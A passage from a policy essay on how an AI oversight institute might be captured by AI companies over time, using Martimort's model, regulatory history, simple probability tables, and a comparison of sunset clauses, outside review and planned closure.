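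The economist David Martimort formalised this idea in a 1999 paper. No court will enforce a secret exchange of favours between a firm and an official, so each must trust the other. Suppose a firm promises an official a future job that she values at 10, and she needs something worth at least 6 to keep quiet. She will accept only if she thinks the firm has at least a 60% chance of keeping its word. A new firm might not seem that reliable, but one that has kept such promises for fifteen years probably will.

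In Martimort's model, a legislature that foresees this problem gives the agency less discretion as it ages. Stricter rules leave the agency fewer favours to sell, but also less room to use what its staff know. This could explain why an old agency looks bureaucratic even if nobody has captured it.

The Interstate Commerce Commission fits the life cycle only loosely. Olney predicted in 1892 that it would come to adopt the railways' point of view. In 1911, when the Commission was 24 years old, it refused the railways a general increase in freight rates. In 1952, however, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that it depended on the railways for political support and favoured them over truckers and barge companies. Congress abolished it at the end of 1995. Olney was therefore wrong for at least two decades. During that time, a 1906 law that strengthened the Commission seems to have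 mattered more than its age.

An AI institute's risk of capture probably changes with politics and staff as well as age. Regular turnover could reduce this risk, because a new official has no history of favours with a company. But if the company's representatives stay for decades while the institute's staff rotate, its representatives will know far more than the institute's staff about how earlier disputes ended.

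### What durability protects

Suppose that each year an institute has a 3% chance of being abolished and a separate 2% chance of being captured, and that it never recovers from capture. The chance that it still exists and has not been captured after twenty years is (0.97 × 0.98)²⁰, or 36%. The chance that it still exists at all is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, which leaves an 18% chance that it exists but has been captured.

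| Yearly risk of abolition | Yearly risk of capture | Alive and uncaptured after 20 years | Alive but captured | Abolished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| 1% | 2% | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| 3% | 0% | 54% | 0% | 46% |

Cutting the risk of abolition to 1% raises the chance of a healthy institute from 36% to 55%, but it also raises the chance of a captured one from 18% to 27%. Removing the risk of capture would produce almost as many healthy institutes and no captured ones. Founders who can make only one of these improvements should therefore ask how much harm a captured institute would do. A captured research institute might just waste money, but a captured accreditor could certify unsafe models for decades.

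The calculation may be too favourable to durable institutions. If capture brought an institute powerful supporters and reduced its annual risk of abolition from 3% to 1%, the chance that it would still exist but be captured after twenty years would rise from 18% to 22%.

Bernstein's life cycle would add to the problem because the risk of capture would rise as institutes age. If the yearly risk were 1% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 5% in the third, about 67% of surviving institutes would be uncaptured after twenty years, the same as with a constant 2%. After thirty years, 40% would be uncaptured, compared with 55% at the constant rate. A rising risk would justify reviewing old institutes more often than young ones, but nobody has measured the actual rates.

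### Sunset clauses, outside review and planned closure

A sunset clause, which closes a body on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, is the most direct way to stop a captured body from lasting forever. It has worked at least once, when Congress in 1978 scheduled the Civil Aeronautics Board, perhaps the best American example of capture, to close at the end of 1984, and it did. But before the deadline, the economist Alfred Kahn, who became the board's chairman in 1977, had started to reverse the capture by letting airlines compete.

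Texas has used sunset reviews for most of its state agencies since 1977. Through these reviews, legislators have abolished about 40 agencies outright and about 50 more by moving their work elsewhere. An agency can also close without anyone deciding to close it, if legislators fail to renew it. In 2019 legislators disagreed about whether to move the regulation of plumbers to another agency and passed no renewal, so the governor had to keep the plumbing board open with an emergency order.

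An AI company could exploit that weakness by delaying the vote, as it could with a levy that expires. The director would also have a reason to avoid harsh findings in the year before the deadline, just as she would before a grant renewal.

Outside review is safer if the reviewers must find a specific failure before they can close anything. Wallsten's outside reviewers would have no stake in winning the next evaluation contract, and his budget sets aside $300,000 a year for the board, audits and outside reviews. The agencies that use the work of RAND's federal research centres also assess them continually, but such agencies would be poor reviewers for an institute that must be willing to displease its funders.

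Whether a review helps can depend on who conducts it. Suppose that reviewers examine the institute in the first row of the table once, after ten years. They have a 60% chance of closing it if it is captured and a 10% chance of closing it by mistake if it is not. After twenty years, the chance that the institute is open but captured would fall from 18% to 11%, and the chance that it is open and not captured would fall from 36% to 33%, which seems a worthwhile trade.

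Now suppose AI companies influence the reviewers, who then have a 60% chance of closing a healthy institute and a 10% chance of closing a captured one. The chance that the institute is open and healthy after twenty years falls to 15%, and the chance that it is open and captured is still 12%. This review would be far worse than none. Having scientific academies in several countries each appoint a reviewer would make it harder for one government or company to control the result.

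Some founders choose a closing date and allow no renewal. The American industrialist John M. Olin wanted his foundation to spend all its money within a generation, because he feared that later staff would use it for causes he opposed. It closed in 2005, 23 years after his death. A fixed closing date prevents a captured institution from lasting forever, and nobody can lobby to renew it. It also lets the institution spend its capital, not just its income. An institute with $250 million that earned nothing above inflation could spend $12.5 million a year in today's money for twenty years.

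Planned closure suits a limited task, such as that of the three-year institution Harris and Deb proposed, better than a yearly assessment that should continue for as long as companies build frontier AI. Nobody knows whether AI will need less oversight in twenty years. Staff would also start looking for other jobs well before the closing date, and many of the best offers would come from AI companies.

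The founders could let the institute continue by default after the assessment. If outside reviewers found capture or drift, they could replace the trustees, and they would close the institute only if the new trustees failed to fix the problem. Any remaining endowment should then go to another institute with a different board rather than back to the donors, so that a company could not get its money back by helping to close an institute that had criticized it.
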